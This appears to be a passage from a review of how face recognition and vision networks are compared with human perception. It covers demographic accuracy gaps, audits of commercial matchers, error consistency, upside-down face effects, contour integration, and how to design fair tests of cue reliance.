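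Hair seems to explain much of the difference in face matchers' accuracy between men and women. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2020) found that accuracy stayed lower for women after photographs with a partly covered forehead were removed, and even after a network was trained on equal numbers of men and women. But *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reduced the excess of false non-matches among women by equalising how much of the face was visible. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) balanced the photographs for how hair covers the face, and the gap largely disappeared for two matchers. The later papers probably narrowed the gap because they controlled for the whole visible face and not just the forehead.

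Comparisons between racial groups have the same weakness. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) notes that they mix skin tone with face shape and hairstyle. The way a test set is built can also add differences between groups. On Eclipse, one ArcFace network scored 95% for Black men and 65% for White women. However, Wu and colleagues had picked the hardest 1,000 same-person pairs for each group from pools that initially held about 1,800 for Black men and 7,000 for White women. The hardest 1,000 pairs from a larger pool are likely to be harder, so these scores do not estimate the network's accuracy for each group in ordinary use.

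### Audits of closed systems

Outside testers of a commercial matcher can usually submit two photographs and receive a similarity score. They can use these scores to measure error rates on a given set of pairs at a given threshold. If two photographs differ only in an edited beard, they can also show that the beard changed the decision.

Testing a commercial face matcher from the outside cannot show how it reached its decision. The matcher in the greyscale experiment may contain a network that learned to ignore colour, or it may convert every photograph to grey first. A system may tolerate a new hairstyle because its software crops away most of the hair. Some failures occur before matching, as when system 1 could not find a face in one of Hancock's photographs. An auditor can also misread the results if the system was trained on pictures of the people in the test. One of Hancock's tests used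 photographs of Dutch television presenters, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the systems had trained on pictures of them.

Scores also need calibration. Ramesh and colleagues had to set Amazon's threshold at 96.6 out of 100 for a false match rate of 0.1%, but at 65.0 for a rate of 1%. They calibrated it on synthetic faces, so the same thresholds may give different error rates on real ones. A company can also replace its network at any time, so the 2019 results may be a poor guide to the same companies' current products.

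Researchers can also change one part of the system when a network is open. Ramesh and colleagues compared two versions of AdaFace with the same training data but different depths. When they made Indian women bald in the images, the 100-layer version failed to match 2.7% of the pairs and the 50-layer version failed to match 22.7%. An outside auditor could have measured either failure rate, but could not have traced the difference to the network's depth.

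## Where comparisons between networks and people fail

A network and a group of people can get the same score on a test by using different cues. Their scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to cues, such as differences in viewing time.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two observers who each recognise 90% of a set of pictures may fail on quite different ones. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency, which measures whether two observers tend to fail on the same pictures. It starts from *c*<sub>obs</sub>, the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated observers with accuracies *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> would agree by chance on a share

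$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

of the pictures. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that could occur:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

It equals 1 when the observers always succeed and fail together, and 0 when they agree no more than chance predicts.

Suppose two observers are each 90% correct and agree on 86% of trials. Chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so *κ* = 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. Out of 1,000 pictures, each observer gets 100 wrong, and they share 30 of those errors. If their errors were independent, they would share about ten. Their 86% agreement looks high only because both are usually right.

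On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, pairs of people averaged a *κ* of 0.331, while a person paired with ResNet-50 averaged 0.068. CNNs agreed much more with one another. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 differ greatly in depth and wiring, yet they reached 0.793, the highest value for any pair. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies.

A high *κ* would not have established that networks and people use the same strategy. Two sorting programs can put every list in the same order by different steps. Agreement measured by *κ* is an even weaker test, because *κ* is calculated only from whether each answer is right, so a network that calls a cat an elephant counts as agreeing with a person who calls it a dog.

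A low *κ* can also mislead, because unequal accuracy limits its maximum value. If one observer is 90% correct and the other 50%, they can agree on at most 60% of pictures. Chance agreement is 50%, so *κ* cannot exceed 0.20. On the conflict pictures, CNNs score far below people because they prefer texture and the shape answer counts as correct. Part of their low *κ* therefore reflects only that preference.

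Error consistency is also a noisy measure. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) estimated its margin of error by repeatedly resampling the trials. Even with 400 trials, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in a widely used comparison of 52 networks. The main result of that comparison, that people agree with one another more than networks agree with people, remained after this analysis, as averaging over many conditions makes the comparison steadier. The ranking of the networks was less reliable, because every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten could have been second best at matching human errors.

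More recent networks have not closed the gap. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual images for networks trained on web data, reports values of *κ* between 0.15 and 0.45 for networks and people. These are higher than ResNet-50's 0.068, but the increase is not a measure of progress because the pictures and accuracies also differ.

Face matching is a similar case of equal accuracy. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave ten face recognition networks and 177 human respondents a proficiency test for forensic staff, with 20 difficult pairs of photographs, 13 of the same person and 7 of different people. The respondents included forensic examiners, laboratories that answered as teams, novices, and super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to identify faces. The human respondents rated each pair from −5 (different people)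 to 5 (same person), and the networks gave similarity scores.

Accuracy here is the chance that a random same-person pair gets a higher rating than a random different-person pair, so guessing would score 50%. The networks averaged 87.6%, super-recognisers 88.0% and examiners 91.0%, with no reliable difference between them. Novices scored 76.2% and the laboratories 97.4%. The next table shows how far these groups agreed about which pairs looked most alike, as an average rank correlation:

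| Groups compared | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and all human respondents | 0.27 | −0.19 |
| Networks and examiners | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| Networks and super-recognisers | 0.26 | −0.22 |
| Super-recognisers and examiners | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Towler and colleagues infer from seven pairs that when two different people look less alike to humans, networks rate them as more alike. That is too few pairs to support such a general claim, because one or two unusual pairs could turn the correlation negative. Adding respondents doesn't help when they all rate the same seven pairs. Hancock and colleagues tested commercial systems on many more pairs and found a positive correlation.

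Better evidence that people and networks make different errors comes from averaging their ratings. Averaging improves accuracy most when the raters' errors are unrelated, and in Towler's data, groups that mixed people and networks almost always did better than groups of only people or only networks. The mixed groups were between 92% and 99% accurate.

The two groups of human experts also differed. Examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, and super-recognisers 1.1 hours. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident statements that two different people were the same person, an error that no examiner made. In a separate test, super-recognisers did very well after looking for two seconds, while examiners did better than students only when they had 30 seconds. How closely a network resembles people therefore depends on which people the experimenter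 tests and how much time they have.

### One effect, several possible causes

Turning images upside down impairs people's recognition of faces more than their recognition of other objects, and the same is true of some networks. In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) present this effect as evidence about why human face perception works as it does. CNNs trained to identify people showed the effect, along with other human patterns such as lower accuracy on faces from less familiar races. CNNs trained on objects did not, even when they also learned to detect faces and saw just as many of them. The networks therefore had to learn to tell individuals apart, not just see faces, to show the effect.

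Dobs and colleagues also ran two controls that suggest the effect has little to do with faces as such. A network trained to distinguish cars did worse with upside-down cars, and networks trained on upside-down faces did worse with upright ones. They conclude that these effects in people result from becoming good at recognizing faces, and that the underlying computations may not be special to faces.

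In *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption*, Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham separated the kind of image from the kind of task. They tuned copies of one object-trained network to distinguish everyday objects, bird species, individual birds or individual people. They trained each copy on 30 classes with 100 images per class, and tilted the training images by up to 40 degrees but never turned them upside down.

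Each network showed the effect only for the kind of image it had specialised in. The effect was much larger for individual people and individual birds than for objects or species, and the losses for people and birds did not differ reliably. An effect as large as the one for faces can therefore arise from training on upright images in a task that requires telling very similar individuals apart. On this account, networks and people share the effect because they share a kind of experience, and they may or may not use the same features.

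Tian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about training. They trained two architectures separately on faces and on objects, then retrained only the last layer of each network to recognise 30 people and 30 cups. Both face-trained networks lost more accuracy on upside-down faces than on upside-down cups, and neither object-trained network did.

The networks' errors suggest that their difficulty with upside-down faces may have a different immediate cause from people's. The face-trained VGG-Face classified 83% of upside-down faces as cups, whereas an object-trained AlexNet classified 99.7% of them as faces. Tian and colleagues take this as support for a theory that the human brain processes upside-down faces with its general system for objects. But people can still see that an upside-down photograph shows a face.

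Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, argue that training on objects can be enough for face processing to emerge. They froze five object-trained CNNs except for the last layer, which they trained to sort pictures into faces and objects. Turning the pictures upside down lowered the networks' accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points for faces but did not lower it for objects.

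However, the task alone could have produced this pattern. An upside-down face looks less like the upright faces in training, so a network that must choose between "face" and "object" will call it an object more often. The same shift can only raise accuracy on upside-down objects, and two of the five networks did classify those slightly better than upright ones. Tian's test, in which networks had to identify particular people and cups, is closer to what psychologists measure in people.

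An effect found in both networks and people is more informative when researchers also test the mechanism behind it. Psychologists have long proposed that people see an upright face as a whole, so that changing one part alters how the others look. In *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers*, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026) looked for this inside networks by altering only the nose in a picture. A vision transformer has a separate list of numbers for each patch of the image, so they could measure the change in the nose patches separately from the change it caused in neighbouring ones.

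In face-trained transformers, changing neighbouring patches was enough to shift the identity. The effect was much weaker when the face was upside down, and object-trained networks did not show it. This is better evidence of human-like processing than the loss of accuracy alone, although the experiment did not test people on the same altered faces.

None of these results shows whether a network relies on the shape of a face or its surface. Turning a picture upside down moves the pigmentation around the eyes as well as the outline of the jaw, so a network that relied on either could fail. The same problem affects contrast inversion, which impaired the older CNNs far more than people.

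### Good predictions from many models

Researchers often look for a model of human vision by testing which network best predicts people's judgements. Jozwik and colleagues compared 16 models on 232 pairs of synthetic faces, ranging from a comparison of raw pixels to networks trained on faces or objects. No single model predicted people's judgements best. Participants agreed closely about how different the faces in each pair looked, with an average correlation of 0.80 between participants, so the data were consistent enough to reveal a poor model.

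VGG-Face, a network trained on faces, predicted the judgements best, but not reliably better than an active appearance model, a statistical description of facial landmarks and skin patterns. Fifteen of the participants later judged a second set of faces. VGG-Face again predicted their judgements best, but not reliably better than several other models, including two networks trained on objects and GIST, a fixed summary of the edges in a picture that involves no training on faces.

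The models nearly tied because their predictions were similar, with an average correlation of 0.81. Combining all 16 models predicted people's responses no better than the best model alone. Jozwik and colleagues also kept the angle and lighting constant, which they acknowledge makes it harder to reject models that work directly from images. A simple summary of edges can track differences between frontal faces, but would probably do worse when heads turn.

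In May 2026, Guo and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, tried to break such ties by adjusting sets of face pairs until the networks ranked them in conflicting orders. They did this because two random faces that differ a lot tend to differ in shape, colour and detail at once, so almost any model will rate them as dissimilar.

The study tested six networks, all with the VGG-16 design. Two were trained to identify people, one from photographs and the other from synthetic Basel faces. Two were autoencoders, one trained on each kind of image. The fifth was trained on inverse rendering, or estimating the shape, surface, expression, pose and lighting that produced a Basel face. The sixth was trained to classify ImageNet objects.

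The experiment used three kinds of face, with both random and specially chosen pairs of each. There were 12 sets of pairs for each of these six conditions, and 12 people judged each set, which makes 864 participants. Each person ordered 72 pairs, six at a time, from most to least alike. A network's score was the rank correlation between its order and the person's. The table lists the networks that predicted people best:

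| Faces | Random pairs | Pairs chosen for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Basel, frontal | No reliable difference | All except the identity network and autoencoder trained on Basel faces |
| Basel, varied angles | Inverse rendering; identity (Basel); autoencoder (photographs) | Inverse rendering; autoencoder (photographs) |
| Photorealistic | Identity (photographs) | Identity (photographs); objects |

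Across all six conditions, the inverse rendering network, the identity network trained on photographs, and the object classification network tied for first place. The other three did reliably worse. The pairs Guo and colleagues chose separated networks that had tied on random frontal faces, as intended. But even the best networks predicted people's responses less well than the agreement between participants would allow.

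The network that did best changed with the kind of face, which may partly reflect what each network was trained on. The inverse-rendering network had trained on Basel faces and did especially well on them, while the identity network had trained on photographs and did best on photorealistic faces. Guo and colleagues also trained each kind of network in only one way, and other training methods might have changed the ranking.

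Of the three models that tied, one had learned to estimate shape and surface separately, and another had learned to classify objects. If both predict people's responses equally well, we cannot use the prediction score to determine which facial features people compare, which is the problem Daube and colleagues tried to solve.

Success on one measure may not carry over to another. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections, did so well on Brain-Score that its developers called it the best current model of the primate visual pathway for recognising objects. But on conflict pictures, its error consistency was 0.711 with ResNet-50 and only 0.066 with people, about the same as ResNet-50's 0.068 with people.

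Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) extended this objection to much of the field in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. They argue that most benchmarks use images that were not chosen to test a hypothesis, so a network can predict people's responses well by using features that merely correlate with the ones people use. They want models to explain experiments that vary one factor, and say that networks have explained almost none of psychology's findings.

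The upside-down effect is a counterexample to the last claim, and Dobs and colleagues reproduced several other classic findings. Guo's experiment answers the complaint about benchmarks, because prediction can test hypotheses when the pictures are chosen so that the hypotheses predict different results. The central objection still applies to rankings based on random pictures. It is also supported by the experiments in which people ignored coloured patches that a network readily learned to use.

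### Gaps created by unequal conditions

A network may do worse than people because of how they were tested. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes that people and machines may take a test under different conditions. Firestone distinguishes performance on a test from underlying competence, and therefore calls for "species-fair" comparisons, which place comparable constraints on people and machines.

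Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that most of a reported gap between people and a network disappeared when the test images were chosen differently. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs until people could only just recognise the object. A slightly tighter crop made human recognition collapse, but a network's accuracy fell much less. Those crops were at the limit of human recognition, not the network's. When Funke and colleagues searched for crops at the network's own limit, its accuracy collapsed in much the same way.

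"Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines" warns against inferring human abilities from a network's success. In one case study, a ResNet-50 trained to tell closed outlines from open ones did well on pictures like those in training but often failed when the lines looked different. It had therefore not learned the general idea of a closed outline that people would apply. In another, a network without feedback connections succeeded at a visual reasoning task that researchers had thought might require them. People may still use feedback for this task, but success at it is not evidence that they do.

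People and networks are often tested under different conditions. People usually see a picture for a fraction of a second, while a network processes every pixel at full precision. The answer options can also favor one side, as the silhouette buttons in the original conflict experiment may have done. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* lists fatigue and background knowledge as further differences. An algorithm can repeat a task indefinitely without tiring. It has only the skills it was trained to develop, whereas a driver looking for pedestrians cannot set aside everything else they know about how people behave. For famous faces, people's background knowledge includes years of seeing them in films and photographs.

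An experiment on broken outlines shows how much such choices matter. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on pictures of everyday objects such as bananas and shovels. They replaced each object's outline with fragments, either short lines that followed the outline or dots with no direction. The number of fragments ranged from 12% to 100% of the most that would fit without overlapping.

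People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 12 categories, so guessing would score 8.3%. The researchers tested networks in two ways. Some gave their usual ImageNet answers, which the researchers mapped onto the 12 categories. In the other version, the researchers fitted a new final classifier to each network's features, using 120 other fragmented pictures. The trend lines that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to the results imply these average accuracies:

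| Observer | 12% of fragments | 35% of fragments | 100% of fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% |
| Networks, new classifier | 25% | 35% | 44% |
| Networks, ImageNet answers | 7% | 11% | 15% |

With all the fragments present, the new classifier reduced the gap from 68 percentage points to 39. The networks therefore encoded more about these objects than was clear from their usual answers, as expected from Firestone's argument. The remaining gap persisted even though the classifiers had trained on labelled examples of the fragmented pictures, while people had only 24 practice trials with other objects. People did see the same objects repeatedly as the number of fragments increased, so Lonnqvist and colleagues tested ten more people to control for learning from this repetition.

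Accuracy varied widely around the average. It correlated at 0.81 with the number of training images, and the type of architecture mattered much less. A few networks trained on billions of images came close to people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI vision-language model that was not among the 1,038 networks, also came close without any extra training. GPT-4o is now old, so the average gap is probably a poor guide to current vision-language models.

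People did better with short lines than with dots, which suggests that they join aligned pieces into a continuous outline, a process called contour integration. Many networks also did better with lines, and those with a larger advantage tended to be more accurate. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that networks can learn contour integration from enough data, and that it underlies human-like recognition.

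Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, draw a more cautious conclusion from an experiment with the same numbers of people and networks. Networks recognised the full-colour photographs perfectly, but most were only slightly above chance on fragments. Recognising objects therefore does not require contour integration, and the two abilities may be separate in people too. This caution seems justified, because the correlation across networks in the 2025 paper is between two scores on fragmented pictures and provides little evidence of how networks recognise intact photographs.

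A lack of feedback connections does not explain the failures. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) studied contour integration in networks that process a picture in a single forward pass. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* reports that even simple networks of this kind can connect fragments into outlines.

One can use Firestone's distinction to explain away any failure by saying that the test concealed the ability. Researchers can test this explanation by predicting which change to the test would reveal the ability, such as a new classifier, a different list of answers or a longer viewing time. If the change makes no difference, the explanation becomes less plausible.

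### What a fair test of cue reliance requires

To test whether a face matcher relies on skin more than people do, researchers would have the network and human participants classify the same pairs of photographs as showing one person or two. The faces should be new to both, or both should learn them from the same photographs. The researchers would also have to set the network's threshold so that it classifies intact pairs as "same person" about as often as people do.

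The pairs need to be difficult enough for differences to show. Klein and colleagues recommend an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%, with at least 1,000 trials per observer. If people started at 75% and the network at 99%, equal losses in percentage points could mean different things, and the unequal accuracies would also limit *κ*.

Suppose people and a network both start at 75% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%, and smoothing the skin lowers people to 65% and the network to 55%. The network has lost ten points more than people have. It has kept a fifth of its above-chance accuracy, while people have kept three fifths. If each score comes from 1,000 independent trials, the 95% margin of error on the ten-point difference is about 6 points. With 100 trials per score, it is about 18 points, and a real difference could easily go undetected. Variation between participants would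 widen both margins.

Smoothing faces could still reduce a network's accuracy more than people's because smoothed faces are unfamiliar to the network. Researchers could check this by testing the network on a second alteration that looks equally unusual but leaves the skin intact, and by testing a copy of the network trained on smoothed faces of other people. Human participants would also need practice with smoothed faces.

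Smoothing the skin at several strengths would show whether the result depends on one arbitrary setting. Showing that the network relies on skin more than on shape would also require a matching series of changes to the shape of the head, comparable in size to the changes to the skin. The researchers should also compare the network's errors with those of individual people, using the error consistency between two people as the standard. Two people looking at the same faces also disagree about many of them, so a *κ* of 0.3 between a network and a person may be as high as can be expected.
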